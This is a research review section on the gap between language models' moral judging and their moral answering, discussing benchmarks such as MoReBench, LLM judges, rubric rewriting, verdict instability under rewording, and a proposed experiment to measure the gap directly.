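Song and colleagues found no gap between judging and producing answers on a set of factual questions, probably because checking a fact requires the same knowledge as stating it. A model that has never learned the capital of Burkina Faso can't tell whether "Ouagadougou" is right by examining the word.

In 2023 Peter West and colleagues described a "generative AI paradox". Models often matched or beat people at producing answers, but did worse than people at picking the right answer from several or answering questions about text the models had written. Because the paradox compares models with people, a model could show it and still judge more accurately than it produces. But the finding is a reason not to assume that a model can judge at an expert's level because it writes at that level.

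In May 2026, Davidson and colleagues returned to factual questions, using 150 invented facts that no model could have encountered in earlier training. One was that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They trained eight open models on sentences stating these facts, then asked each model what the cure was and, separately, whether a proposed cure was right.

The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. With more training, most became as good at producing it as at recognising it, though one small model never did. Later training on unrelated facts eroded the models' ability to produce the answers much faster than their ability to recognise them.

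This is compatible with Song and colleagues' result. Davidson and colleagues compared how accurately models recognise answers with how accurately they produce them, whereas Song and colleagues measured how much a model's answers improve when it selects among them. A model that recognises "Hoibalbali" but never writes it has no right answer to select, so its gap in Song and colleagues' sense is zero even though it is better at judging than at producing.

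The researchers also changed some of the facts by training the models on sentences that gave a different cure. When asked for a cure, the models then gave the new one. But when asked about each cure in turn, they tended to accept both, since none of the sentences stated that the old one was wrong.

If moral considerations behave like facts, models should be able to raise the common ones, such as that a patient may refuse treatment. They might recognise a rarer one in someone else's reply even when they would not include it in their own. One such consideration could be that the brother in the spare room may not have felt free to object to the memoir. But models have also been trained on arguments for both sides of most moral disputes, so they might approve of whichever verdict they are shown, as the retrained models did with the two cures.

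These predictions are tentative because each invented fact had one correct answer at a time. Davidson and colleagues distinguish factual gaps from computational ones, as in sudoku, and aesthetic ones, as when someone recognises great prose but can't write it. Spotting a missing consideration may be like recalling a fact, but weighing considerations against each other may be more like literary taste, which is much harder to score.

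### Rubrics written by moral philosophers

Because ethics has no answer key, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) had experts write rubrics for *MoReBench*. The 53 experts had training or professional experience in moral philosophy, and nearly two-thirds had doctorates. The benchmark contains 1,000 scenarios and 23,018 criteria. In most scenarios a person needs advice, and in the others an AI system has to make a decision itself.

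For each scenario, an expert wrote at least 20 yes-or-no criteria and gave each a weight. A weight of +3 means that an answer that fails the criterion is fundamentally incomplete, and −3 means that meeting the criterion makes an answer harmful or invalidates its reasoning. A second expert then reviewed the list and removed criteria that assumed a moral claim many philosophers reject.

In one scenario, the leader of a Himalayan expedition has a few minutes to decide whether to turn back. Alex, the most reliable climber, seems slightly confused, which may be a sign of altitude sickness. Alex's friend Maya, a physiologist, thinks she can monitor Alex while the team climbs on. If they turn back, they will lose data that might help doctors treat oxygen deprivation.

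The rubric for this case has 18 criteria with positive weights, which add up to 45, and two with weights of −3. An answer earns the weight of each positive criterion it meets and 3 points for each negative one it avoids, and the total out of 51 is converted to a score from 0 to 100. The formula printed in the paper doesn't quite match this description, so the example follows the description. Suppose a reply tells the leader to turn back.

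| What the reply does | Points available | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Meets 14 positive criteria, such as reaching a clear conclusion | 35 | 35 |
| Doesn't mention that turning back could delay a medical treatment | 3 | 0 |
| Doesn't mention that sickness in the strongest climber may be a warning for the others | 3 | 0 |
| Doesn't mention the work of caring for Alex if the symptoms get worse | 2 | 0 |
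| Doesn't mention that climbing on may show more respect for Maya's view | 2 | 0 |
| Doesn't suggest leaving Alex behind with Maya | 3 | 3 |
| Claims that turning back is universally the correct option | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 51 | 38 |

The reply scores 38 out of 51, or about 75%. A reply that recommended continuing the climb could score just as well, because no criterion gives points for either verdict.

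The rubric still reflects a moral position, because the expert who wrote it treated the case as open. People who think the case has an obvious answer will find some of the marking perverse. An experienced mountaineer, for example, might think that nobody should ever lead a confused person higher, and would lose three points for saying so.

### How well models mark answers against a rubric

Someone also has to decide which criteria an answer meets. Chiu and colleagues had two experts do this independently for three models' answers to 100 scenarios. The experts' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If two people would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.75 means they agree on 87.5% of the criteria.

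The researchers then gave the same task to LLM judges and compared the results with the experts' marks. They used the F1 score, which falls when a judge credits an answer with something it lacks or overlooks something it contains. The best judge, GPT-5, scored about 77 out of 100. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, scored about 76 at roughly an eightieth of the cost, so the researchers used it for the rest of the study. These scores are each judge's lowest across several groups of answers.

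This kind of marking is narrower than judging moral advice. A judge mostly has to check whether an answer includes a particular point, and could do that without any opinion about whether the team should keep climbing. The experts did the harder part when they decided which points an answer should include.

Mistakes in marking can still make it hard to choose between two good answers. Suppose a judge marks 77% of criteria correctly, each rubric has 23 criteria of equal weight, and the mistakes are independent. If one answer deserves a mark ten percentage points higher than another, the expected difference between their marks shrinks to about five points, and random errors mean the judge would give the better answer the higher mark only about two times in three.

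### Good arguments for opposite verdicts

Chiu and colleagues also checked whether the rubrics measure the quality of moral reasoning. They picked 30 cases and had six experts write three arguments for each, all defending the same randomly assigned verdict. The experts wrote the low-quality argument as an average middle-school pupil would, the medium one as a college student would, and the high-quality one as a trained philosopher would. Five other experts wrote high-quality arguments for the opposite verdict.

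The low-, medium- and high-quality arguments received significantly different scores. But the high-quality arguments for opposite verdicts averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that chance could easily explain.

So it seems possible to grade moral reasoning without ranking the verdicts, as the third view predicts. In the case of the dying friend's poems, a grader using a rubric could mark down the adviser who forgot her son and give the two careful advisers equal marks.

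The test is weaker evidence for this than the numbers make it seem. Experts wrote the low-quality arguments under instructions to ignore important considerations and overlook some of the people affected. A checklist of considerations and people would almost certainly detect those omissions. The evidence would be stronger if the rubrics also detected an argument that mentions everything but weighs it badly.

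The comparison of opposite verdicts could miss a bias in the rubrics. If the rubrics had favoured the more cautious option by ten points in every case, about half the arguments in each group would have benefited, because the researchers assigned the first group's verdicts at random. The two averages would still have been nearly equal. Comparing all the arguments for caution with all the arguments for risk would be a better test.

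Some rubrics probably favour a verdict, because the instructions allowed experts to require a particular conclusion when they thought all reasonable arguments led to it. That seems sensible for a case like robbing someone at gunpoint, but it makes the benchmark's neutrality depend on which cases the experts consider hard.

### Asking models to write the rubric

When Chiu and colleagues scored the reasoning of 14 models, they found that the models did well at avoiding harmful recommendations but on average met fewer than half of the criteria about how different considerations bear on one another. Scores on mathematics and coding tests didn't predict how well a model would do.

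Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that these results make models look worse than they are. The experts had written rubrics, or lists of criteria, while the models had written open answers to the dilemmas, so Zhu and Lazar gave models the experts' task. Seven models wrote rubrics for 100 of the cases, and GPT-OSS-120B judged whether each rubric expressed the point behind each human criterion.

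| Model | Human criteria captured by its rubric (weighted %) | Score of its open answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

The difference is largest for the four small models. Mistral 7B, for example, listed most of the experts' considerations, but its advice scored only 54. It may be able to identify many considerations that it leaves out of its advice.

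Zhu and Lazar also argue that the human criteria are often too demanding. In one case, a student wants to keep a German shepherd at college. The expert's criterion required the answer to assess "honestly" whether a small dormitory room would be suitable and humane for a large, active dog. A model's criterion required only that the answer consider the dog's welfare and whether campus life would suit it. The same answer met the model's criterion but failed the expert's. Across 5,181 such pairs, answers met the human criterion 81.4% of the time and the model's criterion 89.4%.

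Under the benchmark's instructions, criteria should describe what most good answers would contain, not one particular line of argument. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 human criteria for 500 public cases against this rule and rewrite those that broke it. Gemini 3.1 Pro then reviewed the changes. The two models changed 44% of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

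Part of this increase is fair. One human criterion required an answer to explain that refusing medication would leave the user's therapist unsure how to proceed. An adviser could give excellent advice about the medication without making that point.

But the rewritten version only required the answer to address the practical implications of refusing, including the effect on future care. Almost any relevant answer would do that, so scores may have risen because the test became easier. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 under the new criteria, compared with 90.2 for the far larger Claude Opus 4.6. The small model may reason almost as well, or the new criteria may no longer detect the difference. Scoring the experts' low-, medium- and high-quality arguments with the rewritten rubrics would help show which explanation is right.

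General criteria are also worse at catching omissions. Advice about the memoir would meet the criterion "Considers the effect on her brother" if it mentioned his embarrassment but not whether he was free to refuse. A specific criterion would catch this, but it would also penalise good advice that overlooked some less important point, and no wording avoids both problems.

### Why this is not yet a generator–verifier gap

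Zhu and Lazar compared two production tasks, and found that models mention more considerations when they list them than when they give advice. The difference in the table, 89 against 71, therefore does not show that models judge moral answers better than they write them. Although people use rubrics for judging, writing a rubric is a form of production, like writing an answer key.

A person could list 25 things that bear on whether the team should turn back, but a good adviser with only a few minutes would also mention just the most important ones. Leaving out the grant funding might even improve the advice. Zhu and Lazar make a similar point, and add that giving advice requires a model to organise the considerations into a coherent argument.

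The two columns in the table also measure slightly different things. GPT-OSS-120B graded open answers on whether they met each criterion, but it graded rubrics on whether they expressed the criterion's underlying point. A vague rubric item such as "considers everyone affected" might be counted as expressing the point behind many specific criteria. Comparing each model's rubric with the human rubric for an unrelated case would test for this. If a rubric about a German shepherd captured half of the criteria about altitude sickness, the figures above 80% would be much less impressive.

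Another concern is that models did much of the checking. GPT-5.4 decided which human criteria to rewrite, although its own answers were among those that benefited. When GPT-5.4 and two other models judged whether criteria were general enough, they approved 81% of those written by models and 60% of those written by the experts. The models that wrote criteria may have followed the instructions more closely than the experts did. But the models that judged them may also prefer criteria that read like their own, and agreement among the three wouldn't rule that out. Zhu and Lazar suggest that people should supervise rubrics written by models in future benchmarks.

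The same caution applies to their finding that models' rubrics contained more than twice as many unique considerations as the experts'. Models and experts were about equal on consequences, harms and benefits. Most of the models' advantage came from criteria about how to reason, such as connecting the reasons to the conclusion or framing the dilemma in a balanced way. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some of these may not count as moral considerations.

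Their results do suggest how a gap could arise. A model could write a rubric and compare its draft advice with it to find what the draft left out. If the consideration about the brother appeared in the rubric but not in the draft, the comparison would improve the advice.

### Verdicts that change with the wording

A judge is of little use unless it gives roughly the same verdict each time it sees the same case. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested the consistency of four models from 2024 and early 2025 on 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models decided whether the narrator, the other party, both or neither was at fault.

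The researchers then had another model rewrite each post without altering the conflict. Trivial edits, such as a new sentence about the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as changed when the models read the same post twice. Retelling the story from another point of view, or without the forum's jargon, changed 24.3%.

In one post, a man had tried to talk his girlfriend out of drinking Earl Grey because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models judged that nobody was at fault. The researchers then left his actions unchanged but replaced his closing question about whether he was wrong with a more confident statement, "I don't think I did anything wrong here". Three models now judged him to be at fault.

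If both versions of each case have the same single right verdict, the models' average accuracy over the two versions can't exceed 88%, by the same reasoning as for the philosophers whose verdicts depended on the order of the cases. A change of verdict might be justified, though, since a man who is sure he did nothing wrong may be less considerate than one who asks. The researchers acknowledge that even a change in point of view can alter how responsible someone seems.

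The verdicts also depended on how the researchers asked for them. Having models explain their reasoning before the verdict, instead of after it, changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the same instructions into the system prompt, which sets out a model's general task, changed 22.5%.

Dropping the instruction to judge had the largest effect. When the models saw only the post and could reply as they liked, they blamed the narrator alone in 9% of cases, compared with 38% when they had to choose a verdict. These open-ended replies mostly offered reassurance and practical suggestions, and about a fifth contained no clear verdict.

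Of these studies, this one comes closest to comparing a model's advice with its judgments of the same cases. A model may tell a man that his concern for his girlfriend is understandable and then, when required to assign blame, call him paternalistic. The results don't show which response is better, because the researchers had no independent measure of who was at fault. The model is also judging the man's behaviour, not another adviser's reply. A second model had to infer verdicts from the free-form replies, a task the human annotators found difficult. They agreed on the exact category for about two-thirds of the replies they checked.

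Verdicts that both or neither were at fault changed much more often than verdicts that blamed only the other party, which rarely changed. A model that gave inconsistent verdicts when it read the same post repeatedly was also more likely to change its verdict when the wording changed. So models are least dependable in ambiguous cases, where people have the most reason to ask for help.

Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported in 2025 that models preferred inaction to action more strongly than people did. Most of the models also tended to answer "no", so their advice could flip when the researchers reversed the wording of the question. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2026 study by Andrew Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

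If the same model writes and judges an answer, the same bias may affect both steps. A model biased towards inaction will tend to recommend it and then rate that recommendation favourably.

### Whether models really recheck their answers

Some models write out long reasoning before they answer, and part of it often looks like judging. The model reaches a tentative verdict, writes "but wait", and considers an objection. If this checking is genuine, the model both generates and verifies while producing a single answer.

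van Nuenen and Sachdeva examined 9,831 such chains from three models. They distinguished strong checking, which engages with an alternative and could change the verdict, from weak checking, which adds some hedging and moves on. Two human raters usually agreed about which was which, so the difference is visible on the page. A model then labelled the full set and found some form of checking in 46% of the chains.

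Verdicts were less stable in cases where models checked them. When a model checked its verdict under all three ways of asking, it gave the same verdict each time in 38% of cases, compared with 76% of cases where it never checked.

Checking did not necessarily make the verdicts worse. When one model checked its verdict on a case, the others did so 85% of the time, which suggests that hard cases lead to both checking and unstable verdicts. But the models' reasoning clearly didn't remove the effect of how the researchers asked. QwQ-32B, which checked most often, was the least stable, and the researchers describe it as cycling through alternatives without settling on one.

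Stability is also a poor measure of whether checking works, because a model that corrects a mistake has to change its verdict. A better test would give a model the beginning of a chain of reasoning that contains a mistake, such as the assumption that the doctor in the letter about the trust fund works long hours only to pay the bills. A model that checks properly would detect that this contradicts the letter, while one that has only learned to write "but wait" would continue with the mistake.

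### Sophisticated language and the choices it supports

A judge can also mistakenly reward answers that sound wise. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600 responses from 13 models to six well-known dilemmas, including Kohlberg's story about Heinz and the drug. LLM judges sorted the responses into Kohlberg's stages and placed 86% at Stages 5 and 6. The researchers estimate that only about a fifth of human responses fall at those stages.

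Even the smallest model reasoned mostly at these stages, and the results varied little between dilemmas. Kasat and colleagues call this moral ventriloquism. They think that human raters reward the language of mature moral reasoning, so models learn it in training without the development that usually comes before it in people.

The comparison with people is weaker than it looks. Models were trained on a great deal of moral philosophy, and probably on many sample answers to the Heinz dilemma, whereas most people Kohlberg's followers interviewed had not read that much of either. A philosophy student who had prepared for the interview might also sound like a Stage 6 reasoner throughout. An LLM judge might assign a high stage to any response that mentions human dignity.

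Kasat and colleagues also compared the stage of each model's reasoning with the choice it made. The two matched fairly well, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some models gave Stage 5 or 6 reasons for choices that the researchers associated with Stage 3 or 4. The mismatch was largest in three medium-sized models and smallest in large models trained to reason at length.

This mismatch is hard to interpret because people at any of Kohlberg's stages can defend either choice in the Heinz dilemma. A model that appeals to human dignity and then refuses to steal may be inconsistent, or it may have a Stage 5 reason for refusing. Researchers could test whether the justification is detached from the choice by asking the model to defend the opposite choice in a new conversation. If it appealed to dignity just as confidently, the first appeal probably had little to do with its original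 decision.

(GPT-OSS-120B, the judge in both rubric studies, was one of the three models with the largest mismatch. That doesn't make it a bad marker, since deciding whether an answer mentions something is a different task.)

If nearly all answers use the same elevated language, a judge that relies on language will see little difference between them. Letting it choose an answer would then barely improve the advice, even if some answers were much better than others.

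### Good answers and moral competence

Julia Haas and colleagues made a more general argument in *Nature* in 2026. According to Zhu and Lazar, they distinguish moral performance from moral competence and think current tests establish performance at most. A model performs well if its answers are acceptable, but to be competent it must also give those answers for the reasons that make them right.

An LLM judge can also choose the better reply for the wrong reason. Suppose it prefers the reply that asks whether the brother felt free to refuse. It may prefer that reply because his housing is relevant, or because the reply contains a question. Either reason leads to the correct choice in this case, but a judge that prefers questions would also choose a reply that asked about the brother's favourite chapter.

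Performance is enough to show whether a judge improves a particular set of answers. Competence matters when people want to rely on the judge in untested cases, which will include most moral questions that people bring to a model. Zhu and Lazar accept that their results don't settle whether models reach their judgments for the right reasons.

Researchers can't observe competence directly, but they can make it less likely that a model succeeds by luck. They can change a consideration that matters and see whether the judgment changes, then change one that doesn't matter and see whether the judgment stays the same. In the memoir case, a competent judge would treat the brother's consent as less of a concern if he owned his own house instead of living in a spare room, but the concern would be the same if the house had a blue door.

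### A direct test of judging against answering

None of these experiments has a model choose among its own moral answers and then tests, by an independent standard, whether choosing led to better answers. Most of the materials for such a test already exist.

The researchers would start with a few hundred cases from a benchmark like MoReBench. Philosophers who disagree about the verdicts would agree in advance on the criteria that any good reply must meet, including specific ones covering points that a careless reply would miss. The model would write two replies to each case within the same word limit. People would score the replies, because another model might share the first one's preferences. They would not know how the first model had judged the replies.

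In a new conversation, the same model would read both replies and choose the better one. It would see each pair in both orders and with several wordings of the instructions, since order and wording can influence its choice. The gap is how much higher the chosen replies score than the average reply.

Suppose the two replies differ by 12 points on average, and the chance of picking the better one doesn't depend on the size of the difference. The formula from Motwani and colleagues then gives these results.

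| Way of choosing | How often it picks the better reply | Gain in average score |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 50% | 0 points |
| The longer reply | 60% | 1.2 points |
| The model's own choice | 65% | 1.8 points |
| Perfect judgment | 100% | 6 points |

In this example, the model judges better than chance, but most of its gain could have come from preferring the longer reply. Without the second row, the model would seem to judge much better than it does.

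The researchers could then have the model write a rubric before choosing. If its choices improved, this would suggest that the considerations Zhu and Lazar found in models' rubrics can help models judge. The researchers could also add a reply by a person or a stronger model to each pair, in case the model recognises good advice it never writes. The added reply would matter most for models like those that recognised the invented cure before they could name it.

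Pairs of replies with the same verdict would test whether the model can judge reasoning, but results from pairs with opposite verdicts would be harder to interpret. If the model always chose the reply in favour of the leader turning back, even when the reply in favour of climbing on had better reasoning, the researchers would know that it preferred one verdict, but they couldn't use the philosophers' criteria to determine whether that verdict was right.
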